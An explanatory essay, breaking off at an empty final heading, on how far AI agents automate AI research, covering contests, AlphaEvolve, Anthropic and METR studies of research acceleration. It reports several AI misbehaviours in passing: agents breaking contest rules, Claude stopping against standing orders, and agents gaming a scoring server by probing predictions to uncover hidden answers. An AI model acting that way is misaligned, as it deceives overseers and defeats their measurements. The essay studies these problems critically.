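For two weeks, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, worked on a public contest to train a model with 124 million weights. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a target error, and entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings. The two coding agents carried out about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips. Claude's best result was 2,930 steps and Codex's was 2,950, against a human baseline of 2,990.

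Claude's lead of 60 steps is an improvement of 2%. About 20 of those steps came from removing things. The agents tended to keep adding things and rarely checked whether the old additions still helped. A thorough round of removals showed that some of Claude's additions were harmful.

People intervened around 100 times. Most interventions were only checks on what the agents were doing, but in others the staff corrected an agent that had broken the contest rules, moved it off a method it had spent too long on, or restarted it. In one important correction, the staff had to explain that the agents should keep improving on each new record, not just beat 3,500 steps, although the written instructions had included this from the start.

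Claude also kept stopping. Its instructions were to work on its own and to send out a research subagent when it ran short of ideas. Instead it would decide that it had reached a conclusion, ask for direction and wait. It spent about 22 hours of its first run waiting. At one point it declared the search exhausted and sat idle for two and a half hours, until someone wrote to it to keep the loop running. Codex hardly ever stopped, though it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

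A person therefore made some of the later starts, although the standing instruction had left them all to the agent. One restart also changed what Claude worked on. When the loop came back up, it fetched recent public proposals, including Contra-Muon, a new optimizer variant that a human contestant had posted. Claude built its record on that variant. Neither agent reliably looked for new proposals during a run, so Claude might have missed Contra-Muon without the interruption.

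Prime Intellect's later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, relied less on the agents' obedience. It tested 18 models in 153 runs without internet access, some of which lasted eight days. Each agent received a rulebook and a short message that included the words "never stop, never ask for input", and it received the message again whenever it got stuck. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model eight times from random starting points that it couldn't choose. A checking program that it couldn't edit then compared the average error with the target. The margin was strict enough that an unimproved method would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. The software enforced these limits, whereas autoresearch relied on a written instruction not to edit one file.

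The best model in this experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, started from 3,290 steps and reached 2,726. The human record by then was 2,600, so the model had closed 82% of the gap between its starting point and the record. Prime Intellect warns that results vary widely between runs. The company usually launched at least three runs per model and continued the best one if it looked promising, which favours lucky runs.

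### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an *evaluator*, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns a score. The outer loop puts some earlier candidates from a store into a prompt, Gemini models propose edits, and the evaluator tests the results. Good candidates go into the store for the loop to build on later. Autoresearch follows a single line of descent, while AlphaEvolve follows many at once, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its archive.

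The method suits problems whose answers a computer can check with little computation, such as finding a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using few multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 2×2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies two 4×4 grids with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that needs 48. An evaluator can confirm that such a procedure gives the right answer and count its multiplications, even if nobody understands how the model produced it.

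AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, which bears directly on self-improvement. Training a large model involves running certain small routines, called *kernels*, an enormous number of times. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the work in one of Gemini's training kernels, which made that kernel 23% faster. Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve reported that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

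The two figures are compatible because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. If its share of the total is p and it becomes 1.23 times as fast, the total falls by p × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.19p. A saving of 1% implies that p was about 5%, so even an infinitely fast kernel could have saved only about 5% of the training time.

Google's engineers chose this kernel as a problem worth solving, supplied the evaluator, and put the winning version into the system that trains Gemini. Schmid calls a model that improves the code that trains the model "the recursive loop in a single sentence", which leaves out these human steps. The models that proposed the faster code did not benefit from it, because their training was already over. A later Gemini model could benefit, but only after people had started its training run, and it could help improve the training code in turn only if people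 then installed it in AlphaEvolve.

A faster kernel makes the same model slightly cheaper, not better, and someone has to decide whether to spend the saving on more training. The loop would be recursive in the strict sense only if the next Gemini model found better improvements than the last one did, and a faster kernel is no evidence of that.

| Decision | Autoresearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
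| Goal | The person who writes program.md | The engineers who choose the problem |
| Scorer | Karpathy's evaluation code, which the agent has orders not to change | The evaluator that the engineers write |
| Resources | A person provides the machine, and the code limits each run to five minutes | The engineers set the computing budget |
| Start | A person for each series, then the agent under its standing instruction | The engineers for each problem, then the outer loop |
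| Acceptance | The agent, using the score and its own view of the code's simplicity | The outer loop, using the evaluator's scores |
| Stopping | A person who interrupts it, or an agent that stops against orders | The engineers, or the end of the budget |

The row on acceptance covers only decisions made inside the loop. In both systems, people still make another acceptance decision outside it, when Karpathy moves changes to a larger model or when Google's engineers put a kernel into use. This decision comes up rarely but has far greater consequences than any single cycle.

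### A larger model and a fixed test

Karpathy's experiments take little enough computing to be repeated hundreds of times. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a model where each attempt takes much more. The Amazon team had agents carry out the *post-training* of a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights. Post-training is the further training that a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The agents were competing in a public contest on logic puzzles run by Nvidia, which makes Nemotron.

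People first wrote a complete training setup and checked that it worked. In each round, eight identical agents received fresh copies of it. One agent repeated the basic recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent collected the results and looked up the scores on the contest's public leaderboard. A *meta agent* then rewrote the search policy for the next round, under rules it could read but not edit. Advice and recommended settings carried over to later rounds, but the winning recipe never replaced the original setup, so every result could be compared with the same starting point.

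The researchers also scored each recipe on an internal test:

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system placed eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87. Shi and colleagues report that nobody intervened from the time the setup was written until the final submission.

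Shi and colleagues are most interested in what happened after round 3. The agents had pushed the internal score to a record, mainly by training for one weak type of puzzle, but the leaderboard score had barely moved. For round 4, the meta agent stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score, and this worked. They regard this shift as a discovery about the search itself, because the system had changed what it counted as evidence.

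That seems partly right. The meta agent did revise the method of later rounds, which autoresearch doesn't do. However, people had anticipated the problem, and the agent's fixed rules already told it to treat the leaderboard score as decisive and to watch for gaps between the two scores. The paper also calls the leaderboard score "held-out", a term for data that played no part in development, although the loop checked that score after every round and used it to guide the next. Some of the last point or two could therefore come from fitting that leaderboard. These results also come from a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

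Shi and colleagues ran the same system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights. They had no human results to compare with, so they claim only that the loop ran to completion at those sizes.

These experiments differ in agent, task and budget, so it is hard to tell from them how quickly agents are improving at this kind of work. *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Anthropic keeps the task the same. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

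Anthropic cautions against reading much into the 52 by itself, because the gain depends on how slow the starting code was. It isn't an estimate of how much faster a real training run would go. The AlphaEvolve kernel, for example, made one routine 23% faster but shortened the whole training run by only 1%. The comparison between Claude models is more useful, and it suggests that agents have become much better at this sort of search within a year. Their improvement hasn't changed who makes the decisions, since Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance and starts the test whenever it releases a model.

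### Whether incremental search is enough

In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, an article on the paper that proposed the five-level ladder of self-improvement, a critic named Bentley argues that loops of this kind don't do the research that a stronger successor would require, and that they still depend on people and hardware.

Prime Intellect spent one stage of its two-week experiment on ideas that had to pass a check for novelty, and neither agent improved the baseline with any of them. None of the 153 later runs produced a fundamentally new method either. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, found four records in a related contest between late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an AI agent alongside a person. It judged the agents' contributions "relatively shallow". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CityNews' *Will AI models achieve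 the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that efforts like Karpathy's had brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

Anthropic replies that AI seldom advances through leaps. Ideas like the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. The contest METR studied partly fits this picture, since its records came from changes to many parts of the training process. If most progress consists of such changes, a system that makes them cheaply could speed up AI development without producing any original ideas.

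This answers only part of the objection. It shows that incremental search could speed up progress, but not that the search could keep going without new ideas from elsewhere. In Prime Intellect's first experiment, the agents needed new human records to keep improving. Fable 5 later did well without internet access, which weakens that finding, but its successful methods resembled published ones, and it may have learned them in training. Prime Intellect itself isn't strongly convinced that what works in a contest with such a small model would help train a large one.

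The second part of the objection is true of every system described here, but it matters less for the pace of progress. Human researchers depend on hardware too. A company could improve its models quickly even if people still chose the problems and put the results to use. Their time would eventually limit the pace, and the limit would come sooner the more often they had to step in. In Prime Intellect's two-week experiment, most of the interventions were only checks, but people still had to restart Claude and correct what the agents were aiming for.

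Better agents may need less supervision during a run, but someone would still have to decide what the run is for. Chen and colleagues divide setting a research direction into two problems, first choosing what is worth evaluating and then checking whether a result is good. Better evaluators can help with the checking. Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve begin after a person has chosen what to evaluate.

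## Agents given an open research problem

An AI system that started its own improvement cycles would first have to decide what was worth improving. In autoresearch and AlphaEvolve, a person made that decision. In 2026, several research groups gave agents broader problems and more freedom in how to approach them. The agents did well when a computer could score each attempt, but badly when they had to judge the quality of their own research.

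### Executing, designing and choosing

Anthropic describes three kinds of work its employees take on as they gain experience. New employees *execute* tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. Later they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and *design* the approach themselves. The most senior employees *choose* which problems the team should work on.

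In research, executing means running an experiment that someone has described. Designing means deciding which experiments would answer a given question, and choosing means deciding which question is worth the time and money. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at well-specified experiments, such as Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals.

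Among the six decisions, choosing a problem counts as setting the goal rather than starting the cycle, because an agent that has chosen a problem may still have to wait for someone to give it a computer.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on *alignment*, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully judge. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studies a small version of this problem, in which a weak model stands in for the people and a stronger model for the future system. The weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The open question is how to train the strong model to do as well as it would with correct labels.

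The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The floor of the scale is the weak teacher's own accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance between them that a method covers:

PGR = (student's accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the weak teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the strong student reaches 80% with correct labels, a gap of 20 points. A method that brings the student to 64.6% has a PGR of 4.6/20 = 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 19.4/20 = 0.97. The accuracies are invented, but the PGRs are the real results, 0.23 for the people and 0.97 for the agents.

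Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents ran for about 800 hours in total, which cost roughly $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Each agent could train models in its own sandbox, post findings on a shared forum and copy the other agents' code. A remote server held the correct answers and returned a PGR for each set of predictions. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment. In one method, the agent trained only on the half of the weak teacher's labels that best fitted how the strong model already grouped the examples internally. That method alone reached a PGR of 0.75.

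The comparison with the two researchers somewhat favors the agents. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time, and they were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also query the server as often as they liked, so some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Some changed one prediction at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

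The methods also did not work equally well on other tasks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and reduced performance on coding. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain of half a point was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may still be untested at that scale. They suspect that they set up the trial poorly, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

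### What the researchers decided in April

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem that suits automation unusually well because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

People also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or reweighting the training data. These directions were vague but made a large difference. When the researchers ran nine agents without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.7. However, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow, because they could not first run a small test of a doubtful assumption.

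| Decision | In the April experiment |
|---|---|
| Goal | The researchers chose the problem and nine starting directions, and the agents chose the hypotheses |
| Scorer | The researchers, with a server that kept the answers hidden |
| Resources | The researchers supplied the models, the machines and the money |
| Start | The researchers launched the agents, which then began each new experiment themselves |
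| Acceptance | The agents decided what to build on, and the researchers disqualified cheating and chose what to try on Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Stopping | The researchers, who controlled the machines, though some agents finished before others |

The agents had more say over the goal than the agent in autoresearch does, but only within the problem they were given. Anthropic says that setting the direction was the only meaningful role left to people.

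More broadly, the company suggests that agents might not need much *research taste*, the sense of which ideas are likely to work before anyone has tried them, if they can test a huge number of ideas cheaply. This is plausible when a server can sort good ideas from bad ones in a few hours. It is much less plausible for the problems that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls fuzzy and hard to supervise. On such problems, the paper argues, a research programme could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, and running more experiments would not reveal them.

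### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain small models and reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

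The score resembles the PGR, except that the top of the scale is a perfect result. If a model resists 40% of jailbreaks before training and 85% after, it has closed (0.85 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the *geometric mean* of these scores, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, so a method that closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

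For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the study's team carried them out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score and the human researchers could not. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and choosing the best favours lucky attempts. The agents needed several hours to pass the best human idea, so their first attempts seem to have usually scored lower than it did. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat.

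The size of the agents' lead also depends heavily on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. Anthropic shows the agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closing 20%, but that 20% is the average of six people's ideas. In the same post, Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a far smaller lead.

The study also tested whether agents need people to set a direction. In 30 runs, an agent began with one of the human ideas and could abandon it after a fair trial. In another 30, the agent chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well, and giving five parallel agents different human ideas did not help either.

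This seems to contradict the April experiment, where different starting points helped a lot. The August agents used a newer model and began with a survey of published methods that four other agents had compiled. They mostly followed that literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. The comparison shows that the agents could pick a promising direction from existing work once people had named the failure and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether human ideas help, since both groups read the same papers.

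One part of the study comes closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures, while Anthropic's own training had to deal with many others. People assigned Sonnet 5 to work on Opus 4.8, and it could not change the training method.

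### Unpublished questions judged by their authors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without an automatic score. They found two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper and had it write its own conference paper. The original researchers, who had spent months on the question, then reviewed the agent's paper. The agent could not look up their answer because it wasn't online.

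The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far one can control them. The second was how to detect when the data going into a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for computing.

The papers scored 2 and 1 on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, so engineering failures don't explain the low scores. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

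The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents went wrong in choosing between them. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped the ideas for good. In the first project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. In the second, it ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts cannot show that every other attempt would fail.

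AI reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts and raised many of the same objections that the human experts later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, but they never went back to look for a better approach, although they had plenty of time and more than half of their model budget left. They took feedback only where it asked for small changes, so Salvaggio's statement that the models did not take feedback is not quite accurate.

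In a repeat of the second project, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own harness, failed in much the same way. It did find a real dataset to work with, but it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and had little left when it settled on a method.

The study has obvious weaknesses. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report finding nothing, which may have pushed the second agent towards its sweeping negative claim. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. I would not put much weight on the exact scores, but the logs of abandoned ideas and unspent money don't depend on the reviewers' opinions.

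Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on answering open-ended questions and how much on raising well-defined scores. Open-ended research would matter less if Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement on a smaller scale, using records of its own researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that set the work back before it returned to a useful course. It gave various Claude models only the record from before the detour and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, with access to how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

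The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases. The share rose to 64% with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

The test includes only moments when the researcher chose badly, so these figures do not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says this too, and it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases. If the 64% and the 20% both applied to one model, researchers would have to choose badly in about two-thirds of all decisions before the judge preferred that model's suggestions more than half the time.

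The judge's verdicts may also be unreliable. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's step, which led nowhere, but had to estimate the outcome of the model's step because nobody carried it out. It may also be biased towards suggestions that resemble its own. The 20% result shows that it doesn't always prefer the models' suggestions, but doesn't rule out a smaller bias. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments.

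Anthropic considers the test relevant because everyday research is largely a chain of decisions about what to do next. But whether a next step is good depends on the question, which the researcher in each session had already chosen. The researcher also had access to the machines and some idea of what an answer would look like, and the result of a step often arrived within hours. Someone choosing a problem has to compare questions that have little in common, guess how valuable each answer would be, and commit people and computers for months before finding out.

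The agents in the Kirgis study fixed bugs, reran doubtful experiments and added checks. Most of these were sensible next steps, but none of them revealed that the whole approach was a mistake.

### Choosing the problem

Some agents have gone further and picked their own questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents picked a question in each of five consecutive runs and developed it into a revised paper without research input from people. They had a written instruction to apply a new technology to a problem in society, and in every run they chose a social or environmental question that they could study with public data.

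That instruction strongly influenced what they chose. In earlier trials, the same model had picked computer caches and document retrieval when the instructions named computer science as the field. It switched to social problems after the researchers changed one sentence. The study included no trial without the hint, so it can't show what an agent would choose to work on entirely on its own.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' proposals with what human researchers in the same field later published. The agents often chose the same general directions but seldom the same specific approaches, and their proposals tended to be weaker where they departed from the human research. The paper concludes that agents have more difficulty deciding how to pursue a topic than knowing what to work on. This fits the Kirgis study, in which agents had sound first ideas but followed through on them poorly. However,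 an agent can learn a field's popular directions by reading its recent papers, so matching them is weaker evidence of judgement than it sounds. It also doesn't show that the agent could tell which direction was worth funding.

The companies building the most advanced models don't seem to let agents set research priorities or spending. *rTaste* (2026) cites an assessment by METR, which looked at agents inside four leading AI companies and saw no sign that the companies did so.

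## How much of the work of building the next model AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company can hand most of its research work to AI and still decide what to study and how much to spend. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their models were doing much more of the work of building new ones. In November, METR published an outside assessment of how much this had sped up Anthropic. The figures from all three cover how much work AI does and how quickly the models improve, but none directly measures how often an AI system starts work that nobody asked for.

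### Epoch AI's levels and Anthropic's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, grades research work by automation level (AL), from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, people do the work without AI. AI's part grows with each level, and at AL4 it leads the work while people supervise. At AL5, it works fully autonomously.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic described its R&D Automation Index, which applies this scale to a sample of records of its own AI research. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, where AI does a lot but a person still leads.

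To reach AL5, Claude would have to find the problem itself. Suppose training runs have started wasting computing time and nobody has noticed. At AL4, a researcher would discover the waste, ask Claude to fix it, and check in while Claude designed and ran the tests and wrote the fix. At AL5, Claude would discover the waste, decide it was worth fixing, and finish the job without supervision. Of the six decisions, the goal, the start and acceptance would pass to the AI.

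Claude may sometimes start projects unasked even though none of its work was rated AL5. The scale grades autonomy across the whole project, not just at the start, so a project that an agent began unasked would presumably get a lower rating if the agent got stuck and needed a person's help.

The 26% also depends on how the index weights tasks. Suppose Claude leads nine tasks of one hour each and a researcher leads one task of 31 hours. Claude then leads 90% of the tasks but 22.5% of the hours. Weighting tasks by their importance to the next model could give a third figure. The rise since February is more informative than the 26% itself, provided Anthropic sampled and rated the work the same way both times.

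Claude produced most of the ratings and may be biased towards its own work. In addition, any rater can judge only what the records contain. If a researcher settled on a problem over lunch and then typed a one-line request, the record could make Claude's share of the work look larger than it was.

### Code and the limits of faster coding

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merging code means accepting it into the shared collection that the company's systems run on. Anthropic also reports that its engineers each merge about eight times as much code as before, but cautions that this overstates the gain in productivity. An agent may write 300 lines where a person would have written 50, and a routine test counts the same as a change to the training method.

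Faster coding has exposed a slower step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the constraint at Anthropic is now human code review. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the rule that also limited what AlphaEvolve's faster kernel could save:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the part's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster the part becomes. If writing code took 40% of a project and Claude made it ten times faster, the project would go 1/(0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 1.67 times as fast. To gain more, the company would have to speed up review, experiments or decisions about what to do next.

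### METR's assessment

The best evidence on the speed of the whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held around 15 interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, training runs, headcount and AI use. The Indian Express reports that the data covered three recent unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

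METR based its overall judgement about well-specified tasks partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
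| AECI, across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but calls that figure very uncertain. One reading is that the 80% is a share of the increase in pace. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, AI would then account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and the company would move at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

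The case for 80% rests partly on ruling out other causes. As Rodriguez explains the argument in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The argument depends on how complete the list of alternatives is, and outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning.

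Employees reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Under Amdahl's law, if AI made half of a company's work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the company would speed up by a factor of only 1.85.

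Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance, not from fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would matter more soon. Claude leads 26% of the work, but AL4 work still has a human supervisor, so it isn't fully autonomous. The tasks Claude leads also may not be the ones that contribute most to a new model. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly wrote that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

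### Reasons to doubt the factor of two

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

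Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests for data. According to METR, as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the two Anthropic researchers who worked with it most closely collected data, carried out analysis and gave feedback. METR believes nobody at the company knows more about measuring the acceleration. It could hardly have done the work without such people, but it therefore depended on staff of the company it was assessing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

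AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. The earlier growth rate may also have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary rate look fast. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. The models that count against that reading are unreleased, so outsiders can't examine them.

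The figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, fits METR's estimate least well. To explain it, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling more than the second. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, discusses several of these limitations and still finds the central result significant.

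That seems right about the direction of the change. The confidence interval for AECI excludes a constant rate, and nearly all the other evidence supports the same direction. It is much less certain whether the factor is 1.4 or 2.5.

### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's published estimates of how much of this work AI does rose over the year. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR reported something close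 to such a speedup in November. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also points out that the February report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

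The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses roughly that speed as a warning threshold in its safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document published with the model) put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 followed within weeks. It is higher than the Haiku card's mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the figures don't show that Anthropic sped up by a quarter in the autumn. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including its position on its safety policy.

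### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI has published more about what its agents can do than about its overall pace. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements and added that "people still set our research priorities".

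Help Net Security reported that month that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, so agents completed an even smaller share of all such tasks alone. If they succeeded at 60%, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without help. How much this matters depends on whether people only checked on the agents, as they mostly did in Prime Intellect's experiment, or had to correct the agents' goals.

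OpenAI's definition also assumes that the task is already well defined, so an intern could meet it while working only on other people's assignments. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which The Indian Express describes as a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". A system could meet that description with people still choosing every project, although the description seems to call for more say over what to investigate.

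### Acceleration and initiation

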